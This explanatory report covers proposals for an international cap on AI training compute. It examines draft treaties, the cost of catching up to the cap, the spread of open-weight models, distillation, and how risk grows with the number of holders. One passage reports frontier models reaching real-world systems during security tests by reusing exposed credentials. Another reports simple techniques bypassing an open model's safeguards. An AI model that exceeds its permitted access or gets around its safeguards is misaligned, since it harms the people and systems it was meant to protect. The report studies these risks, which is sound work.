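# Catch-up and the spread of frontier AI under an international compute cap

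## What a training-compute cap limits, and the two aims that conflict

An international compute cap is a proposed agreement among states to forbid any artificial intelligence (AI) training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Its advocates want to stop developers from building systems that nobody could control, and they chose to limit computation because governments can measure it. No such cap is in force, so claims about its effects rest on draft treaties, formal models, measurements of today's AI industry and the record of arms control.

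A training-compute cap stops the leading developers from moving to larger training runs, while the states and firms behind them can still scale up. The ceiling is the largest run the cap permits, and a ceiling-level model is one of the best that a developer can train within it. A late entrant is a state or firm that trails the leaders when the cap takes effect. Catch-up is the process by which a late entrant keeps buying chips and hiring engineers until it also reaches the ceiling. Catch-up may make the agreement easier to accept, but it may also cause proliferation, a growth in the number of independent actors who hold models capable of serious harm.

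### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Developers train a model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing that total with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Their example is the Nvidia A100, an AI chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy roughly 5,300 of these chips for a week at full speed, or about a hundred for a year. A small cluster can therefore reach a large total if it runs for long enough, so inspectors cannot enforce a cap by looking only for the biggest data centres.

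Training compute is a substitute for what governments would prefer to limit, which is what a model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to restrict capabilities directly, but that nobody can confidently predict them before training a model. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without learning the model's design. Compute also tracks capability fairly well. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular pattern, known as a scaling law, as training compute rises, and lower error tends to come with greater ability.

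Training compute is only a loose guide to capability, though. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that further work on a finished model, such as fine-tuning it on selected examples, can improve it as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, usually using about 1% of the original compute. Algorithms also improve, and Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that rate held, in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^24 today.

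Existing law mostly uses compute to identify models that need closer scrutiny. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate the risks and report serious incidents, but may still build it. A 2023 US executive order required companies to notify the government of training above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as a first filter. They argue that compute alone should generally not determine which precautions a developer must ultimately take, but they would accept precautionary measures based on compute if regulators could lift them later.

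Training compute is a crude measure of a model's danger, and its errors matter much more when it is used for a cap than for a filter, because a cap keeps a harmless model from everyone instead of just delaying its developer for an evaluation. A cap also limits only the size of each training run, not how many runs take place, how many developers carry them out, or how many copies of the finished model people operate.

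### Two draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written while Miotti was at the AI company Conjecture, is one of the early full treaty texts. States would prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of any system above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. They would regulate systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, requiring anyone who develops or uses one to demonstrate safeguards such as information security and third-party audits. They would also ban human-level AI, however little compute it took. Miotti expected both thresholds to need lowering as algorithms improved, and provided for a review in Geneva at least once a year. The text left states to negotiate an enforcement agency later, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

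Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, published a far more detailed draft in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* justifies the draft on the grounds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The ban again starts at 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to report the run in advance, open its code and data to inspection, and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10^22, developers would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, to prevent anyone from training an old model well past the 10^24 ceiling. An international body would track AI chips and monitor how their owners use them.

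These numbers are low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, 1,600 chips, costing about $50 million, would reach the limit in a week. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit, and developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025.

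MIRI's draft leaves those older models in use, whereas Miotti's wording would have made it illegal to possess them. Under MIRI's terms, a late entrant could therefore match every model the leaders were still allowed to train but lack the larger ones they had built before the agreement, unless the owners had published them. The drafts also differ on algorithmic progress. Miotti planned to keep lowering the cap. MIRI's draft would let the international body revise it too, but would also have states restrict research into more efficient training, so that a given cap continues to allow roughly the same capabilities.

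The MIRI draft would give authority to an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The council would act by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would maintain the thresholds and a list of permitted training techniques. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

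### Room for late entrants, or a small field

Misuse means deliberately using a model to do harm, for instance to develop a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they can no longer stop or correct it. Miotti's preamble names both dangers. Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned about loss of control, and they set the cap below the amount of training compute at which they expect models built with mid-2025 algorithms to be dangerous.

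If they have judged that level correctly, catch-up does very little harm, since twenty developers of harmless models are hardly more dangerous than three. Catch-up becomes a problem if a model trained at the ceiling can do serious harm, or if a developer who has one could easily move on to something prohibited. Both are plausible. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they describe their threshold as a conservative choice made under that uncertainty.

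One reason to let others catch up is that the agreement needs nearly every government to sign, including many that are behind. The MIRI draft roughly estimates that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would draw level in about six months. A deal between the two countries alone would last until the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years. Under a common ceiling, governments that are behind would forgo a level of AI that nobody else may newly train either. If the cap also froze the present ranking, they would have to accept a permanent disadvantage, which would be harder to persuade them to do and, most people would say, less fair. The leaders have the opposite complaint, that catch-up would erase their advantage. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

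But someone has to monitor every developer near the ceiling. Two governments would have to send inspectors to each run above 10^22 FLOP, and the work grows with the number of runs. Heim and Koessler saw the same problem in ordinary regulation, where cheaper training brings more developers, including less wealthy ones, over any fixed threshold and makes oversight more expensive. Each additional developer might also neglect its safeguards, have its model stolen or break the agreement. Anyone who worries mostly about these problems will want few developers and will be tempted to limit their number by rule.

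The two aims conflict because a late entrant that reaches the ceiling satisfies one and defeats the other. MIRI's draft has this problem too. All parties formally have the same ceiling, but either the United States or China could withhold approval from any sizeable run that a third country proposed, and states outside the agreement would be denied AI chips altogether. Brazil or India, for example, might reasonably ask whether the agreement would let it catch up or only let it apply for permission to do so.

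### Three different counts

People arguing about how many actors "have" advanced AI often confuse three numbers: how many can train a ceiling-level model, how many hold its weights (the file of trained parameters, which is enough to run the model on one's own machines), and how many can use it. Suppose five firms can each train a ceiling-level model. Each has trained one and keeps the weights to itself, and together they serve a million customers over the internet. The table shows three separate changes, each starting from that position.

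| Change | Able to train | Holding weights | Able to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 5 | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| A sixth firm, already a customer, assembles the chips and staff for a ceiling-level run but has not begun it | 6 | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| A criminal group, also already a customer, steals one firm's weights | 5 | 6 | 1,000,000 |
| One firm opens its service to 200,000 new customers | 5 | 5 | 1,200,000 |

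The criminal group in the third row could not train such a model itself and would never appear on a register of capable developers. But it can run the model without the original firm seeing what it does, which it could not do as a customer.

When a developer releases open weights, meaning parameters that anyone may download, run and modify, the numbers of holders and users both multiply, while the number of capable trainers stays the same. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B each took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement could now prevent people from using such published models, though it could prevent large modifications to them. Governments also have reasons to encourage these releases. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source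 AI, a policy that can add holders in countries with no prospect of training a comparable model.

Counting users separately from trainers and holders also shows that the two aims need not conflict entirely. Treaty members could widen access to a model while keeping the number of trainers and holders small, and Miotti's article on sharing the benefits of safe AI is vague enough to allow that. Late entrants might not settle for access, though, since a government that wants AI for its armed forces may not regard an account with a foreign supplier as a substitute for its own model.

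### US–China talks in late 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist. MIRI instead sketches a staged approach. The United States and China would first jointly commit not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would track chips domestically. They would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate verifiable limits on training only after that.

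Some early diplomacy has begun between China and the United States. China's commerce ministry said in September 2026 that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the bulletin on the agreement from China's state news agency, Xinhua, kept to "artificial intelligence" (*Urgent*, 2026).

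The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On 24 November, a Caixin commentary on what the US-China AI dialogue should take up next still gave November as the date of the next round (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). None of the terms announced in September or November limits how large a model anyone may train.

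## How a fixed ceiling changes the number of developers at the frontier

The number of developers that reach a compute ceiling depends mostly on the cost of a training run at that ceiling, and computing gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how falling costs affect leaders and followers. The model doesn't include a treaty, but a cap is easy to add and changes the result considerably.

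### Falling training costs, with and without a cap

Training gets cheaper as chip makers sell more operations per dollar and researchers find algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result. Pilz and colleagues call these gains in hardware price performance and algorithmic efficiency. Together, these gains cut the cost of training a program to classify images from ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

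A developer who spends i dollars gets b = f_h(i) operations, and training with b operations gives performance p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions rise over time. Performance here means a direct measurement, such as a language model's prediction error, not what the model can do in practice.

As training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance requires less spending, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). Any given budget, including those of the biggest spenders, also buys higher performance (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can at first train a model with some "Capability X". After one round of efficiency gains, the large investor can. After another, the company can too, but by then the large investor has something better. Eventually the individual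 can also afford Capability X. The order of the three never changes, and in practice leaders have widened their advantage by spending more. The computing for GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

If a treaty forbids runs above B operations, performance becomes p = f_a(min(f_h(i), B)). A developer who can already afford B can then improve its model only through better algorithms, not through more money or cheaper chips. A developer below B still benefits from all three. The cap therefore removes most of the performance effect for developers at the cap but leaves the access effect in place for those below it.

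Pilz and colleagues discuss a similar case, which they call a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left hardly any room for improvement. Leaders in such a field stop benefiting from cheaper training while smaller actors keep catching up, so the lead slowly disappears. The comparison with a treaty is imperfect because few people want a better digit reader, while a larger language model would still be valuable. Leaders under a cap would therefore have a strong incentive to look for improvements that the rules allow. Performance at the cap would also keep rising slowly as algorithms improved, unless the treaty prevented that.

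Better algorithms do not make it cheaper to reach the ceiling, because a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 operations whatever algorithm it uses. The number of developers who can afford the largest permitted run therefore depends only on chip prices and budgets. The cost of matching a given model, however, falls both as chips get cheaper and as algorithms improve.

### What a ceiling-level run costs, and who could pay

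If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, one dollar buys 7.2 × 10^17 operations. A run of 10^24 FLOP then needs about 694,000 chip-hours, or a thousand chips for 29 days, and costs about $1.4 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy a hundred thousand chips for the same 29 days and cost about $139 million. The assumed speed is fairly conservative. Scher and colleagues' figures for H100 chips imply about 10^15 operations per second per chip, which would cut both costs by roughly 60%.

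The final training run is only part of the cost. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, points out that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Even the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can borrow a lot from the leaders, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A large run also takes skilled engineers. So $1.4 million is a minimum, and a newcomer should expect to spend several times that.

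Nobody has a reliable list of how much each organisation could spend on a training run, so any count of those able to reach the ceiling needs an invented distribution of budgets. Suppose ten organisations could spend $139 million on one run, the price of 10^26 FLOP, and that cutting the price to a quarter doubles the number who can pay. A run at a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would cost a hundredth as much, so a hundred organisations could afford it. Lowering the ceiling therefore lets more organisations reach the frontier, but the models they can train there are weaker.

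The level of the ceiling also affects who the late entrants are. If it were near today's largest training runs, the late entrants would be national projects and the companies just behind the leaders. If it were the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI proposes, a company such as DeepSeek would not be a late entrant, since it has already trained a larger model. The late entrants would instead be universities, mid-sized firms and government ministries.

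To illustrate the growth, we assume that budgets stay constant, that the operations a dollar buys double every two years (the rate Pilz and colleagues cite for AI chips), and that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year (the estimate Scher and colleagues use).

| Years after the cap | Full run at a 10^26 ceiling | Full run at a 10^24 ceiling | Matching the first year's 10^26 model |
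|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139 million, 10 actors | $1.4 million, 100 actors | $139 million, 10 actors |
| 2 | $69 million, 14 actors | $690,000, 141 actors | $7.7 million, 42 actors |
| 4 | $35 million, 20 actors | $350,000, 200 actors | $430,000, 180 actors |

After four years, twenty organisations could afford a full run at 10^26 FLOP, but 180 could afford a model as good as the best one permitted when the cap began. If that first model was already dangerous, the relevant number is 180, and a fixed ceiling does not limit it.

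The two draft treaties would lead to quite different numbers of developers at the frontier. Miotti's draft would lower the ceiling as algorithms improve. If states cut a 10^26 ceiling threefold each year, the best permitted model would never get better, but the largest permitted run would keep getting cheaper, and all 180 organisations would be at the frontier by the fourth year. MIRI's draft would instead restrict research into more efficient training. If that worked perfectly, matching the original model would still take 10^26 operations, and only twenty organisations could pay for them. Restricting research would therefore keep the field much smaller, though it is probably harder to enforce.

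These counts are very sensitive to the assumed budgets. If halving the price doubled the number of organisations able to pay, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would admit 1,000 from the start, and the fourth-year figures for a 10^26 ceiling would be 40 and 3,240. Most organisations that could pay would not want to, and a treaty that tracked chips could be used to deny them chips. But cheaper chips and better algorithms raise all of these numbers, as would larger budgets among the followers.

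### Forecasts of how many models pass a threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, approached the question from the supply of compute. They took 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023 and measured how developers divided training compute between large and small runs. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models that used at least a tenth as much as the largest. They then projected that total compute for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, assumed developers would use 30 to 40% of it to train models for release, and divided that share among model sizes in the historical proportions.

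When Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025, developers had released about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. They expect 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148), with more models added each year than the year before. If the threshold instead moves with the frontier and covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, their median forecast stays flat at 14 to 16 new models a year.

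That flat line depends on the leaders continuing to pull away from everyone else. Under a cap the largest run stops growing, so "within a factor of ten of the largest run" becomes a fixed amount of compute, and the count should start to climb as the other counts do. The forecast is for a world without a cap, so its numbers do not apply under one. It also counts models rather than developers, and one developer may release several. But the database includes only models that are highly cited, expensive, widely used or otherwise notable, so it misses some, especially smaller ones.

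It is too early to judge the forecast. An undated count by Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, barely more than Kumar and Manning's starting figure. But developers now reveal so little that Epoch has to estimate the compute of many models from their test scores, and it may miss others. The underlying trend has at least continued. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the compute of the largest known training run up to August 2026 and finds that it is still growing exponentially.

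Epoch AI concluded from a projection that regulators who use compute thresholds must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it is a sensible option for a reporting rule, but it would defeat the purpose of a cap. The treaty's inspectors would therefore have to cope with many models, unless states also limit how many developers they license.

### How far behind the followers are

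The best current evidence on catch-up comes from open-weight models, because anyone can test them and most of their leading developers are followers with less compute. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them with proprietary models on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The highest-scoring American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open-weight models had similar lags at release: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

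Other measurements give somewhat longer delays, particularly for cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the institute's own estimates since 2025. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking tasks. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a cybersecurity index, which placed it between two OpenAI models released in March and April. The leading closed models scored 171. Some of those scores are based on only a few tests.

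| Source | Date | Subject | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

The real delays are probably somewhat longer than those measured. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Followers may also do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar work. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

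If the leaders stopped at today's level and the best follower continued at its present speed, the follower would catch up in three to ten months. MIRI's rough guess of six months for the nearest Chinese company falls within that range. These measurements cover only the best one or two followers, so they are of very little use for estimating when the tenth or twentieth would catch up.

Running a model of a given quality is also getting much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found that the cost fell 13-fold a year. In early 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science; less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. Because this is the cost of using a finished model rather than training one, its fall adds users,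 not developers. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. If a cap kept new levels of performance from appearing, the slower rate would presumably become the normal one.

### What followers take from the leaders

Followers may stay only a few months behind the frontier and still be unable to reach it on their own. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and asks how companies with so little compute can stay so close. They are probably not more inventive, since experiments need compute too and the richest companies can pay researchers the most. Followers can copy methods, sometimes quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months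 of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals followed within months. But leaders also copy from followers, especially when followers publish their models.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, probably helps followers most. Epoch AI's evidence for this is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, against 97% for R1 itself. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% on that test, but only 34% on a test of scientific knowledge, against 72% for R1. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Anthropic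 has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) that way, when about 4 billion were enough to distill R1.

If followers rely on leaders this much, stopping the leaders might slow the followers too. Something like a test of this took place in 2026, when US companies tightened their defences against distillation, according to 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary whose title asks whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has saved face for the country's models. For over two months, Chinese developers released only smaller, faster models, and critics took this as proof that they had depended on copying. Then in October Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, which stood to cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3 on Artificial Analysis's index. 佘 regards this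 as a clear counterexample to the critics' claim, and Moonshot had already credited the previous model, K3, to its own architecture.

Moonshot's success is only weak evidence against complete dependence. Developing a flagship model takes longer than two months, so Moonshot could have gathered outputs before the defences went up. We also can't infer much from one company about the others that fell quiet.

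A follower below the ceiling can keep catching up even if the cap stops the leaders from advancing. The model it wants to match already exists, other people have worked out how to build it, and its outputs may be on sale. Followers would therefore slow down mainly after reaching the ceiling, when they would have no stronger model to learn from. To delay them before that point, leaders would have to withhold their best models or sell them only to selected customers, which Epoch AI considers a real limit on distillation.

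A late entrant might also distill one of the larger pre-cap models that MIRI's draft leaves in use, and end up with a better model than 10^24 operations would otherwise produce. A rule that counted only the new model's operations would leave out the compute used to train the older one.

Theft would also become more rewarding. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors and governments to try to steal the weights of the best models. Stolen weights currently lose their value quickly. For example, the best model of early 2025 is already worse than some that anyone can download for free. If the frontier stopped advancing, stolen weights would remain close to the best available for years, and so would published ones.

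### Why the gap may not close completely

Two developers with equal training compute can still have unequal models, because f_a differs between them. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and a follower's methods are a year out of date. A full run at the ceiling then gives the follower what the leader could get from a third of the compute. Secrecy preserves such differences. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023, and Pilz and colleagues believe that efficient methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. Under a cap, better methods would be the leaders' main way to stay ahead in training, so they would presumably guard them more closely. A ceiling on single runs would still let them run as many small experiments as they could afford. MIRI's restrictions on research would hinder those experiments,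 so a treaty that slowed the whole field would also help followers catch up.

Data could have a similar effect. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models may be able to pull ahead by continuously training on feedback from their users. A late entrant with few customers would have far less of this feedback. The size of the advantage would depend on how strictly the treaty limits further training of existing models.

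The longest-lasting inequality would probably be in the compute for running models, because a cap on training does not limit it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. With identical models, the United States could run roughly seven copies for every Chinese one, or give each copy more time to work on a problem. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that leaders whose models are no better than anyone else's could still run more of them, or run them faster, to find and block attacks. The capacity added each quarter is doubling about every nine months, so a state that reached the ceiling five years late might have an equally good model but be able to do far less with it.

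Large companies could also keep their customers after losing their technical lead because, as Pilz and colleagues note, they can build their models into products people already use, such as a search engine or office software. If there were already twenty nearly identical models, a private firm might decide that building another would never be profitable. A government that wanted its own model for military use would have less reason to care about profit.

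## How misuse and accident risk grow with the number of holders

Each organisation that holds a dangerous model might publish it, lose it to thieves or have a serious accident with it. Suppose n holders each have an independent chance p of such an incident in any year. The chance that none has an incident that year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one incident in a year is about 5% with five holders and 26% with thirty. On average, the first incident would come after about 20 years with five holders and after less than four with thirty.

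Nobody has measured p for ceiling-level models, and 1% is only an illustration. But the formula can be used to work out how much more careful each holder must be as their number grows. For thirty holders to have the same combined risk as five, each would have to cut its yearly risk from 1% to about 0.17%.

### Where the simple model breaks down

Many incidents are not independent, because they share a cause. Suppose thirty holders all run the same data-centre software, and a flaw in it is the only way to steal their models. If thieves have a 1% chance of finding such a flaw each year, the yearly chance of a theft is 1%, rather than the 26% it would be if each holder separately faced a 1% risk, but the thieves could then rob all thirty at once. Accidents can share causes too. In summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations,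 mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Four leading developers had much the same accident within a few months, which suggests that similar models and testing methods produce similar failures.

Holders also differ in how much risk they pose. If five have a yearly risk of 0.1% each and a sixth has a risk of 10%, the combined yearly risk is 10.4%. Without the sixth, it is 0.5%. Which developers reach the ceiling can therefore matter much more than how many do, particularly if late entrants take less care than the leaders. The same applies to anyone a developer shares its weights with. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's Llama, which leaked online a week after Meta offered it to researchers on request.

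The formula is least useful for estimating misuse risk after one holder has published its weights. Anyone can then download the model, so further holders add very little to the risk that a criminal will get one. Users can remove a published model's safeguards and the developer cannot recall it, as AISI notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Some developers, such as Moonshot, publish their best models as a matter of policy. If one of them reached a dangerous ceiling and kept to that policy, the chance of a release would be close to 100% however many other holders there were.

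Accidents do not level off in this way, because every organisation that trains or modifies a ceiling-level model can have its own accident. Misuse through a paid service depends instead on how many customers a developer has and how well it screens them, so one firm with a million customers could be a bigger problem than ten firms with a few hundred each.

### How one optimistic developer can decide for everyone

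Unlike theft or an accident, publication is a developer's choice, possibly made with good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. Even if all of them care only about the common good, some will overestimate the benefits. The person with the most favourable estimate acts, and the others cannot stop them. The more people who can act, the more likely someone is to take a harmful step.

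One of their examples is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew it, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

In the formal model, V* is the true value of the step, and each of N agents estimates it as V* plus a random error. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. If V* is negative, an agent wrongly acts with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), and at least one agent does so with probability 1 − F(−V*)^N. The formula is the same as before, but p now comes from honest disagreement about the consequences.

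The table gives the chance that at least one developer takes the step of publishing a ceiling-level model, assuming that developers' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit.

| Developers able to publish | Publication does 1 unit of net harm | Publication does 2 units of net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

With five developers and one unit of harm, publication is more likely than not, even though each developer has an 84% chance of correctly deciding against it. Better evidence would make publication much less likely. If safety tests halved the typical error, its chances for one unit of harm would fall to those in the right-hand column.

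Real developers read the same research and often run the same tests, so their errors are not independent, and the true chances are lower than those in the table. But they also publish to win customers or influence, which raises the chances. Publication may also do more good than harm, in which case having many developers is an advantage, because a few overcautious ones cannot keep a useful model from everyone.

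Agents who understand the problem can partly correct for it by assuming that their own estimate is the highest and demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four agents should act only if its estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. If publication does one unit of harm, the higher threshold cuts the chance that anyone publishes from about 50% to 9%. An online reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, similarly argues that the curse does not apply to agents in general, since those who allow for it largely escape it. But developers would need to know roughly how many others could publish, and a company that expected to profit from publishing might not want to correct for the curse.

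The alternative is to let a group decide. American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar set safety guidelines the following year. National laws are less useful for AI models, because the country most in favour of publication can still allow it. Any rule on publishing ceiling-level weights would therefore have to be international. Requiring unanimous consent would create the opposite bias, since the most pessimistic government could block a useful release.

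Bostrom and colleagues admit that history offers a serious objection. Much progress came from people who acted against the views of their peers, and most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies were often too hostile to independent action, so the curse could have been a useful counterweight. The objection is a good reason not to suppress unilateral action in general. It is less persuasive for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, because one mistaken release could outweigh many useful ones.

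### What followed the restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview provides some recent evidence on how long a developer can keep a dangerous ability to itself. Anthropic announced the model, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help, in April 2026. The company gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Anthropic, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear improvement in finding them.

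In June, Anthropic opened a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). Followers still seemed to be well behind. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It included results on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

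By mid-September, anyone could download Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues compare its ability to build complete attacks to that of Mythos Preview. In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in that comparison, although CAISI also took GLM-5.3's hacking ability seriously enough to publish its own assessment.

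Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. AISI still found the model comparable to Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

The restriction on Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months before a similar model became freely available. That period ended when one follower published its model, and it would have ended at the same time even if ten slower developers had also been working on the problem. Having more developers makes it more likely that at least one will be both fast and willing to publish, but we can't tell how much more likely from one episode.

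### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

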